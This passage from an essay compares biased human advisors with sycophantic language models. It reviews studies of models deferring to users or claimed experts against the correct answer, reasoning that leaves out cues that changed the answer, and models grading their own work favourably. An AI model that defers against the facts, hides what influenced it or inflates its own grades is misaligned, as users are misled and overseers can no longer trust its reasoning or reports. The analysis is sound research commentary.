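Four scores would also address the doubt about leniency in ELEPHANT. The mother and the daughter would each ask the model how much blame she deserves and how much the other does. A lenient model would assign little blame to either of them, while a deferential one would blame the mother less when she asks than when her daughter does.

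#### The companies' political tests

A test that uses only two of the four scores can miss one of the biases. If the invented marks were 8 when the essay matches the user's politics and 5 when it doesn't, the lean would be zero and the shift would be 3 points. Suppose a test compared only the help left-wing users get with left-wing essays and the help right-wing users get with right-wing ones. Both scores would be 8, and the assistant would look perfectly fair.

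Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025, has this problem to some extent. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for help with the same topic from opposing political positions, and another model grades whether the two replies are equally thorough, engaged and well supported. The test also counts refusals and checks whether replies acknowledge opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, compared with 97 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

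The scores are reasonable evidence that a model does not help one political camp more than the other, but weaker evidence of whether it tells each camp what it wants to hear. Equally good replies are the right result when users ask for persuasive essays for opposing sides. When users ask whether a policy works, equally well-argued replies that reach opposite conclusions are a sign of deference, but they would not lower a score based on comparing quality. Anthropic also wrote the criteria and used its own model as the main grader, although it checked the results with other models, including one from OpenAI. The prompts were single requests about American politics, so they do not cover long conversations in which a user keeps pushing.

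In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI varied the asker's slant by writing about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One of its own models graded the replies for bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or amplifying the user's emotional language. Replies to neutral or mildly slanted prompts stayed close to neutral, while replies to emotionally charged prompts were moderately biased. Strongly liberal prompts had a larger effect than strongly conservative ones.

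That result suggests some shift toward the asker, and perhaps a lean as well, since a model with no lean would presumably respond to both kinds of pressure equally. But the scores combine several kinds of bias, and the conservative and liberal prompts may not have been equally provocative. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics, so this figure mainly reflects how rarely the subject comes up and is weak evidence of how the model treats someone who raises it.

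## What advisors and models report about what influenced them

After the allegiance experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent the forensic experts their scores so each could see how they compared with the others. Murrie told Pacific Standard that public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the ones likely to favor whoever hired them, while older experts suspected younger ones and newcomers suspected experienced ones. "Basically everybody thought it was somebody who was unlike them," he said. He gave no figures, so it is unclear how many experts reacted this way.

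The experts' denials are more reasonable than they sound, because the bias appeared only in the averages of the two groups, and experts on the same side could score the same offender more than 20 points apart. An expert whose score was a few points above average could not tell whether the lawyer, his training or the file had raised it. But that uncertainty was a reason for each expert to think he was about as likely to be biased as anyone else, and they did not think so.

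### The bias blind spot

In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked people how prone they were to bias. In one survey, 24 Stanford students read neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students may have grounds to think they reason better than most people, so the next survey asked 30 others to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank, to 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and was significant for only four of the eight biases.

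However, the students thought they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. People notice these failings in themselves. In a third survey, 76 travelers at San Francisco airport similarly thought they were less prone than other travelers to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but not to biases that are easy to notice.

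Pronin and colleagues take this as evidence that people deny biases they cannot see. But most of the biases that were hard to notice were also embarrassing, and embarrassment predicted the travelers' answers better than difficulty of noticing did (correlations of 0.70 and 0.42). Vanity could therefore explain much of the result. The researchers concluded that the two causes reinforce each other.

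Telling people about a bias they had just shown did not help many of them recognize it. In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80 percent of people overrate themselves in this way, and asked how the most objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said these measures would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Some of the other 60 were presumably right, but at least 14 were wrong if only half of the students can be better than average.

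The last study used a fake test of social intelligence. The researchers randomly gave one student in each of 20 pairs a high score and the other a low score. In 15 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. The students in those pairs then read about this self-serving tendency and rated, from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced their opinion of the test. On average, they rated their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57. Nearly all of the difference came from high scorers, who thought the low scorers were making excuses. Because the partners disagreed about the test, the study doesn't show whether people see more bias in others generally or only in those who disagree with them.

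The researchers think the blind spot arises from disagreement. People cannot observe the processes that bias them, so their own opinions feel like plain perceptions of the facts. When someone else sees the facts differently, they conclude that something must have distorted that person's view. Pronin (2007) later added that people judge their own bias largely by introspection, and find no sign of it because bias mostly works without awareness. They cannot introspect for other people, so they judge them by their words and actions. An auditor who sincerely asks himself whether he is independent may therefore take a clear conscience as evidence that he is.

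### Explanations that miss the real cause

People also make mistakes when they explain a particular judgment. In a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 passersby said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked.

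In another of their studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold. Those who saw the cold version mostly found his looks, accent and mannerisms irritating, and said that this had made them like him less. In fact, disliking him had made these traits seem irritating, since only his manner toward students differed between the two versions. A forensic expert could easily make the same mistake. An expert asked to explain a high psychopathy score would probably point to the offender's glibness, although working for the prosecution may have made the offender seem glib.

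Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgments by working out what would plausibly have caused them, instead of remembering what did. Their best evidence comes from students who read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students got a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so those who had read it seem to have had no better information about their own reactions.

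Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Other psychologists have since argued that people have some access to the causes of their judgments. Even if people only guess at plausible causes, as Nisbett and Wilson claim, they will often be right when the real cause is obvious. A client is a much more obvious influence than the position of a stocking, which may be why the agents who valued E-Settle admitted to some bias, though they badly underestimated it.

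### Planting a cue in a model's prompt

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a cue such as a note that an expert favors option B. If the answer switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

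*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the two best-known earlier studies. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers to difficult questions without appearing in the models' explanations. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length. When one of six kinds of hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

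Young ran a similar test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions from two standard knowledge tests. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hint meant to test sycophancy attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, so it measures deference to an expert more than to the user. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and used a panel of three other models only for the remaining cases.

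| Hint | Answers changed to match (of 5,976) | Reasoning acknowledged it, according to Claude | According to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
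| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor. The reasoning nearly always mentioned him, but Claude classified it as relying on his opinion only about half the time. Perhaps the models often mentioned the professor and then presented his answer as their own conclusion, much as a biased advisor would cite the file. Or Claude may have applied too strict a standard. Young reports that different automatic judges agreed on these cases barely more often than chance.

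The low figure for the model's supposed earlier answer may be partly an artifact of accidental switches. A sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to first place, yet 186 answers switched to it, many of them probably by accident. If about 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also accidental, more than a quarter of those 650 involved no influence to acknowledge. The test also misses influence that does not change the answer, which happens when the push is smaller than the model's firmness, in Yao and colleagues' terms.

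Acknowledgment rates also depend heavily on the wording. Young measured a 75 percent rate for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed sycophancy cues 45.5 percent of the time and acknowledged 43.6 percent of them. Models often left out the cue in all of these studies, but the rates varied.

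#### Reasoning and final answers

Models' final answers reveal much less about what influenced them than their reasoning does. By a rough keyword count, the models in Young's study mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning and in none of its final answers.

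Mentioning the influence does not prevent it, however. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes cases in which a model works through a problem at length, reaches the correct answer, and then gives the hinted answer instead. DeepSeek-R1 was fairly open about this. In one answer, it noted an inconsistency in the professor's choice and wrote that the professor's emphasis on that choice "overrides this inconsistency". It followed the professor in 328 of 498 cases.

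Two other studies reached different conclusions about how often a model's reasoning matches its answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found that the reasoning and the answer were usually either both sycophantic or both sound. The rates of sycophancy in reasoning and in answers differed by an average of only 1.39 percentage points after one message and 0.77 points over several. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that under sustained pressure the reasoning contained both the correct option and the one the user was pushing. The studies measure different things. The first counts reasoning that argues for the user's wrong answer as consistent with giving that answer, even if the reasoning never mentions the user.

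#### Preferences instead of wrong answers

A model can also tailor its answer to a user's views on a question with no correct answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. One scenario was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also revealed something about the user, such as whether he was liberal or conservative. Among answers that matched the user's side, the researchers measured how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Reasoning that only mentioned the user's views did not count.

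The information came either in the user's message or in the result of a search tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history. All 15 models recorded the decision more often when the information came in the user's message than when the same text came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. All 15 also recorded it more often when a summary stated the preference than when they had to infer it. The models are therefore least likely to disclose the kind of influence that auditors usually face, where nobody states what the client wants.

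These rates depend on the judge. A second judge model scored the same transcripts and found more stated decisions for every model tested. Each question had only two sides, so some answers may have matched the user's side by chance. To limit this, the researchers used only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. When they instructed the models to credit their sources, the difference between user messages and tools narrowed for seven of the 15 models. For the Qwen 3.5 models, it narrowed mostly because they became less open about preferences in the user's message.

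### What would count as a model's private judgment?

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) contains the closest equivalent for models to the private valuations in Moore and colleagues' experiments. The researchers took questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered correctly, and added a user's belief in a plausible wrong answer. In one version, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might reply. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer. In both, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness.

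The user's mistake shifted the models' answers by about the same amount whether or not the models were told their answers were private. The researchers checked that the models understood the instructions about the audience and used them when they mattered, so the models probably did not just ignore them. This result is evidence against the idea that models know the user is wrong and agree only to please them, since the models would then have no reason to agree in private.

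Shapira and colleagues think that models mostly treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight. The same wrong claim had more influence when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. But an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so models give the user some special treatment.

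Training for approval could still be the original cause of the agreement. Preference training could produce a habit of agreeing whether or not the user will see the answer, just as a person raised to be polite may stay polite when nobody would notice. Telling a model that nobody is watching also only adds text to the prompt. The experiment shows how the models respond to that text, but researchers cannot take a model out of the situation in which it was trained to agree.

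The comparison with the E-Settle agents is also imperfect. Their private figures were slanted because they had read the company's report as someone's agent, and they could not reread it as if they had no side. Researchers can ask a model the same question in a new conversation without the user's guess, and by design, the models in this study then answered correctly. The model's mistake therefore lasts only while the guess is in the text. If its answer in the new conversation counts as its private judgment, that judgment was never biased, but the answer is more like the opinion of another agent who has never met the client.

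### Looking for the correct answer inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a model's activations still contain the correct answer while it defers. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters questions from the US medical licensing exam. After each question, they added that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought the answer was a particular wrong option.

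The models got the question wrong more often when the person giving the hint had a higher rank. With the physician's hint, accuracy was 15 percent for Llama 3.1, 29 percent for Qwen3 and 34 percent for Gemma 2. The student's identical hint had almost no effect. The size of the drop with the physician's hint is unclear, because the paper gives a starting accuracy of roughly 60 percent but also describes the test as using only questions the models had gotten right.

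A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. Joswin and colleagues applied the same step to earlier layers to see which option the model favored at each layer. In Gemma 2, the hint made no visible difference before layer 28. From that layer on, a physician's hint made the correct option's probability fall sharply and the wrong option's rise sharply. When the hint came from someone lower-ranked, the wrong option did not overtake the correct one.

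They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the letter of the correct option from the activations. They trained it on runs without a hint and tested it on runs with one. Where the physician's hint had changed Gemma 2's answer, the probe's accuracy fell from over 90 percent to about 5 percent. The lower the rank of the person giving the hint, the smaller the drop. The researchers conclude that authority erases the correct answer from the model's internal representation.

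That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. The probe was right over 90 percent of the time without a hint, while the model was right about 60 percent of the time, so the researchers probably tested the probe on questions that the model had answered correctly. On those questions, the correct letter is also the letter the model is about to give, so the probe may have learned to predict the model's answer. When a hint changes that answer, such a probe will predict the wrong letter nearly every time, whatever else the activations contain. This would explain an accuracy of 5 percent, when guessing would give 25 percent. Training a probe on runs with hints would better test whether the correct answer is still in the activations.

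One of the paper's own examples is also hard to reconcile with erasure. On a question about a diabetic patient's urine, Gemma 2 correctly reasoned step by step that bicarbonate would be low, both with and without the physician's hint. But with the hint, it chose the physician's option, which listed bicarbonate as high. The model still had the relevant knowledge, at least when it wrote out its reasoning, but didn't use it to choose its answer. In other cases, it made up facts in its reasoning or argued toward the hinted answer.

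In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), researchers could recognize sycophantic reasoning steps from the activations of four models more easily than correct steps. The difference was between 3.1 and 6.3 percentage points in three models and 13.5 in the fourth. The paper hypothesizes that the model suppresses an answer it knows, which creates an internal conflict that leaves a trace. The trace could also come from something else the sycophantic steps have in common, such as discussing the user's opinion.

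Joswin and colleagues also checked whether models have a general internal signal for trusting an authority. For each question, they took the difference between the activations with and without the physician's hint. Adding it to a run without the hint changed 63 to 82 percent of answers to the hinted option. Adding the average difference over all questions changed at most 7 percent, about the same as a random vector, so the signal seems to depend on the question. Yang and colleagues did find a single direction that made two of their three models more sycophantic, but they tested it on replies to people with bad ideas, where a warmer tone could have raised the sycophancy ratings.

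Shapira and colleagues changed the weights of open models (their adjustable values) rather than their activations. They found a very small set of weights that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models deferred much less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. This suggests that models have no separate mechanism for agreeing with users and rely partly on whatever lets them learn from anything in the prompt.

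### Why a model's reasoning is not a confession

An advisor explains a judgment after making it, using memory, a sense of what usually influences people, and an idea of what kind of person he is. A model writes its reasoning before the answer and then uses that text to produce the answer, so the reasoning is more like thinking aloud than like a later explanation. But how much the answer depends on the reasoning varies. According to Young, when Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted the reasoning of Claude models, the effect on the answers differed a lot from task to task.

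Training also shapes the reasoning a model writes out. Developers often reward reasoning models for a correct final answer, which doesn't specifically encourage them to mention that a professor's opinion determined that answer. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' study, this kind of training made models acknowledge hints modestly more often, but the improvement then leveled off. In Young's own test, training method and model family predicted acknowledgment better than size did. OLMo 3.1 and QwQ both have 32 billion parameters, but OLMo 3.1 acknowledged hints 81 percent of the time and QwQ 56 percent.

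Self-image could make people and models differ in which influences they leave out. The airport travelers were most likely to deny the biases that would embarrass them. Young's models did roughly the opposite, acknowledging an answer obtained by unauthorized access more often than a professor's opinion. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A person protecting his reputation would be more likely to admit to the helpful hints.

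The models probably mentioned the claim of unauthorized access because it is unusual, not because they were more honest than people about their worst influences. Young's version also explicitly told the model to use the information. A professor's opinion is an ordinary reason to believe something, so a model can use it without mentioning it. An auditor who finds his client's explanation reasonable may leave it out of his account for the same reason.

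## Language models that grade their own answers

Young and many other researchers have used one model to judge others, although Maier and colleagues found that different judges can disagree about the same replies. Researchers accept this because human graders are slow and expensive. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that scoring answers with models cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators.

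Language models grade answers in benchmarks that compare assistants, replace some human raters in preference training, and review drafts so that a model can improve them. In each case, the grader and the author may be the same model. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants. This bias would raise the grader's developer in leaderboard rankings and, in training, reward a model for habits it already has.

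### Claude rates how much research Claude leads

AI companies also use models to measure their own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates tasks from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the model does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

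Claude reached AL4 for 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company lists using AI to evaluate AI-generated work as one challenge in such measurements.

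A small bias could matter a lot because so much of the work is just below AL4. If the grader wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, and 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, the true AL4 share would be about 19 percent instead of 26. But the same error would also have raised the February figure, pushing it above 1 percent if more than a tenth of the work was at AL3 by then. A constant bias is therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase, though a growing one could explain more of it, for instance if Anthropic changed the grader or borderline tasks became more common.

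It is also unclear how well research on self-preference applies to this index. In most experiments, a model judges which of two texts is better, whereas for the index it estimates how much of a task the AI did. A model could judge its own writing fairly and still give itself too much credit for joint work, or it could favor its own writing and still credit itself fairly for joint work.

An outside assessment would avoid the problem, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one attempt. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, got extensive access to the company. It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.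 Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment instead of Claude's, although METR did not write the work it assessed.

### Recognizing and preferring one's own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. They took 1,000 news articles with human-written summaries from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarize the same articles.

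In the main test, each model saw two summaries of an article, one of them its own, without being told who had written either. The researchers asked which summary was better to measure self-preference, and which one the model had written to measure self-recognition. They recorded the probability the model gave each option, repeated the test with the order of the summaries swapped, and averaged the results.

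Swapping the summaries was necessary because their order had a large effect on the models' choices. When the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 58 percent, and Llama 2 89 percent. So a summary's position usually affected Llama 2's choice more than its content did.

All three models recognized their own summaries more often than chance. GPT-4 was 73.5 percent accurate, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. The models did worse when they saw one summary at a time and were asked whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 then showed any real ability to tell, and it nearly always answered that it had not written the text, even when it had.

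The models also favored their own summaries. This could simply mean that their summaries were better, but comparing two models' verdicts on the same pairs avoids that problem. Let q be the share of pairs in which fair graders would prefer GPT-4's summary to GPT-3.5's, and let a and b be the amounts by which each model overrates its own work:

- GPT-4's preference for its own summaries = q + a
- GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries = (1 − q) + b
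- sum of the two = 1 + a + b

Two fair graders who agree about quality would give a sum of exactly 1, but Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 1. As with the plaintiffs and defendants, the true quality cancels out, but the result doesn't show which of the two graders was biased.

The models could also differ in taste. A writer who likes short sentences will write them and honestly rate them above someone else's long ones. The sum would then be above 1 even if neither model's grades depended on who wrote the answer.

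#### Training models to recognize themselves

To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Both models became more than 90 percent accurate. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, and training on one collection of articles had a similar effect on the other.

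Fine-tuning might have made the models better writers, in which case higher marks would be fair. The researchers found no sign of this. When graders compared summaries from the fine-tuned and original models, their average preference for the new ones was 0.46, where 0.5 is neutral. (This leaves out some training runs that damaged the models so badly that they wrote summaries containing only the characters 1 and 2.)

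Panickssery and colleagues also trained copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' lengths, counting vowels or always answering "1". These copies followed the same linear trend. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning itself did not produce the correlation.

The correlation between models' scores for recognizing their own answers and for preferring them is weaker evidence that recognition leads to preference than it seems. The questions "which is yours?" and "which is better?" have the same format, so a habit learned on one could carry over to the other. A model trained to choose the longer summary might do so for both questions, and its two scores would then move together even if it couldn't recognize its own summaries. A model that always answers "1" scores 0.5 on both questions when each pair is shown in both orders, so its two scores match automatically.

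The results for individual pairs are also less clear. The researchers measured the correlation between a model's confidence that a summary was its own and its preference for that summary, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. They write that fine-tuning did not change this correlation much. But in their XSUM results, fine-tuning on 500 examples from that collection raised it from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and lowered it from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

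Their most direct test of recognition needed no training. They labeled each summary with an author, sometimes correctly and sometimes swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label, even when the other model or a person had written it. The labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, and they made none for Llama 2 on either collection.

Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove causation. Other studies they cite also differ from theirs on which models are affected. Koo and colleagues found less self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 on question answering, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was better than GPT-4 at recognizing its own fables.

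### Separating self-preference from quality

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studies graders that handle images as well as text, raises this problem with earlier tests that only asked a model whether its text was better than another's. Researchers have since tried several ways to remove the effect of quality.

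*Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a model gives its own answer and subtracts a gold judgment, a reference score that stands in for the answer's real quality. If the model gives its answer an 8 and the gold score is 7, the difference is 1 point. That difference alone doesn't show that the model favors its own answers, because the model may be a lenient grader that would have given the same answer an 8 whoever wrote it.

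*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* uses benchmark scores to group answers of about equal quality, then compares how a grader treats its own answers with a baseline that leaves them out. The baseline is meant to remove general preferences, such as for a certain style or for whichever answer comes first. The paper defines self-preference as a bias in either direction, because models may also mark their own answers down.

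*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) considers questions that are too hard for the grader. A grader that got such a question wrong will often fail to recognize a better answer, and may vote for its own because it can't tell the difference. The paper therefore compares the grader's vote for its own wrong answer with its vote for a wrong answer from a proxy, another model of similar ability:

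self-preference = average of (score for its own wrong answer − score for the proxy's wrong answer)

Suppose a grader gives its own wrong answer a 40 percent chance of beating a stronger model's correct one, and gives the proxy's wrong answer a 37 percent chance. Only 3 of the 40 points are self-preference, and the rest comes from the difficulty of the question.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. *UDA* (2025), a paper about correcting biased graders, compared the scores models gave their own answers with the scores other graders gave those answers. The difference ranged from −38 to +90 percent on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, and from −21 to +56 percent on the paper's own set of questions. Some models underrate their own answers, so whether a grader favors its own work has to be tested for each model.

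These figures are relative to other graders, which may also be biased. A model at −38 percent might be underrating its own answers, or the other graders might be overrating them.

### Recognition, predictable text or repeated mistakes

Recognition is one possible reason for self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed another, that models prefer text they find predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high probability to each piece of a text in turn. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every piece a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every piece a probability of one tenth. A model writes by choosing pieces to which it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has a low perplexity for it. Panickssery and colleagues had their models choose the most probable piece every time, which made the summaries especially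 predictable to the models that wrote them.

A third possibility is that the grader repeats its own mistakes. Suppose a model calculates that 17 × 24 is 398, when it is 408. Asked to grade that answer, the model repeats the calculation, gets 398 again and marks the answer correct. If another model had answered 418, the grader would have caught the error. A model can therefore give itself a better mark without preferring itself or its own style.

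The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | If the author labels are swapped | If another model's text is just as predictable | If both answers are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader recognizes its own text | It prefers the text with its label | It still prefers its own | It still prefers its own |
| The grader prefers predictable text | Nothing changes | It has no preference | It prefers the more predictable answer, usually its own |
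| The grader repeats its own mistakes | Nothing changes | It prefers the answer that contains its mistakes | It has no preference |

The swapped labels on XSUM show that some models respond to being told that a text is theirs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same models favored their own summaries without labels. Wataoka and colleagues reported that models gave predictable text higher marks than human graders did, whether or not the models had written it. That supports the second explanation, since a grader influenced only by authorship would not have favored predictable text by others.

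Recognition and predictability may be hard to separate completely. A model has no memory of writing a summary in an earlier conversation, so it probably recognizes its text partly because the text is what it would have written. Fine-tuning a model to recognize itself could then teach it to give more weight to predictability, so either one could explain the linear relationship that Panickssery and colleagues found.

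*Beyond the Surface* found that the style of an answer and the data used in a grader's later training both affect self-preference. The effect of style fits the second explanation well, but rewriting an answer in a different style also makes it harder to recognize. The proxy in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* helps with the third explanation if the proxy makes the same mistakes as the grader. If it makes different ones, the grader may still prefer its own wrong answer because it grades the mistake as correct.

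An experiment could distinguish the three explanations by using answers already checked against a key, so that the two answers in each pair were equally correct. Half of the grader's own answers would be hard for it to predict, perhaps because another model had reworded them, and half of the other model's answers would be easy for it to predict. A preference for predictable answers, whichever model wrote them, would support Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, while a preference for its own answers even when they were hard to predict would support recognition. Adding wrong answers, including some that repeated the grader's usual mistakes, would then show how much the third explanation contributes. Nobody seems to have made all of these comparisons on the same models.

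### Auditors who check their own firm's figures

In their ethics codes, accountants call a similar problem a self-review threat. It arises when an auditor has to rely on or evaluate work that he or someone else in his firm did earlier. Suppose a firm's consultants estimate what a client's patents are worth, and the client puts the figure in its accounts. The same firm's auditors then have to decide whether the figure is reasonable. Unlike the conflict created when the client hires the auditor, this threat would remain even if someone else paid for the audit.

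If the auditor finds a mistake, his firm would look incompetent, and it might lose the client, face a lawsuit or have to refund the consulting fee. He may also have to tell a senior colleague that she was wrong, which could be even harder than reversing his own decision, as the auditor in Moore and colleagues' four-year story would have had to do.

No experiment has shown that a model has anything like this at stake. The models that compared news summaries gained nothing by choosing their own. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and graded the text, and they don't claim that the model has any idea of itself. When developers train a model on grades, the grades affect what that model becomes, but this isn't evidence that the grading model gave them for that reason.

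Bias in an auditor and in a language model that grades its own answers can look the same from outside. Neither an investor who sees a clean audit report nor a reader who sees a high leaderboard score can tell whether the reviewer protected its own work, liked the work's style or missed an error it would have made itself. Comparing the reviewer's judgments with an outsider's would reveal a gap in either case, but not the reason for it.

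Some of the auditor's problem may not come from money either. Auditors and consultants at the same firm often learn the same methods and use the same software. If both think that a patent keeps earning for 15 years, even an honest auditor with little to lose will see nothing odd in a valuation based on 15 years. Assigning a different team from the same firm would remove some of the personal embarrassment but not solve this problem. A model that grades its own answers has a more extreme version of it, because the author and the reviewer had exactly the same training.

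### Hidden names and panels of graders

Hiding the author's name may reduce a model's bias less than hiding the client would reduce a forensic expert's, because a model can recognize who wrote a text from the text itself, while an offender's prison record doesn't show who hired the expert. Panickssery and colleagues found self-preference even in their main test, which hid who wrote each text.

According to *UDA*, Koo and colleagues found that large models tended to favor their own answers when the answers were anonymous, but did so less when they saw the real names of the models that wrote them. Smaller models favored themselves more when they saw the names. The reason isn't clear, and a model's name also gives the grader information about its reputation. Hiding the names therefore doesn't guarantee that a test is free of self-preference.

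Using several graders from different developers is more promising. Suppose three models are accurate except that each adds 1.2 points to its own answers. A model that is its own only grader gains 1.2 points, but it gains only 0.4 if the three average their scores. The three are then on equal terms with each other, but they keep that 0.4-point advantage over any model not on the panel. Excluding each model from grading its own answers would remove this advantage.

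Using several models as graders works only if their biases are independent. Developers often train models on text that other companies' models wrote, so a competitor's answers may be almost as predictable to a grader as its own. Models may also share mistakes, and three graders that make the same mistake will agree on the wrong mark. For questions with a checkable answer, a key or an automatic test would catch those mistakes, which another grader might miss.

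A developer can also change the grader. *Beyond the Surface* reports that both answer style and a grader's later training data can help reduce self-preference. *UDA* found a range of biases, so it would make sense to measure each grader's bias before choosing a remedy. A correction that assumed every model overrates its own answers would make the scores less accurate for a model that already underrates its own.

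## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and other remedies for biased advisors

Companies almost everywhere choose and pay their own auditors, so researchers can rarely compare these audits with ones done by auditors chosen and paid by someone else. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) set up that comparison with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

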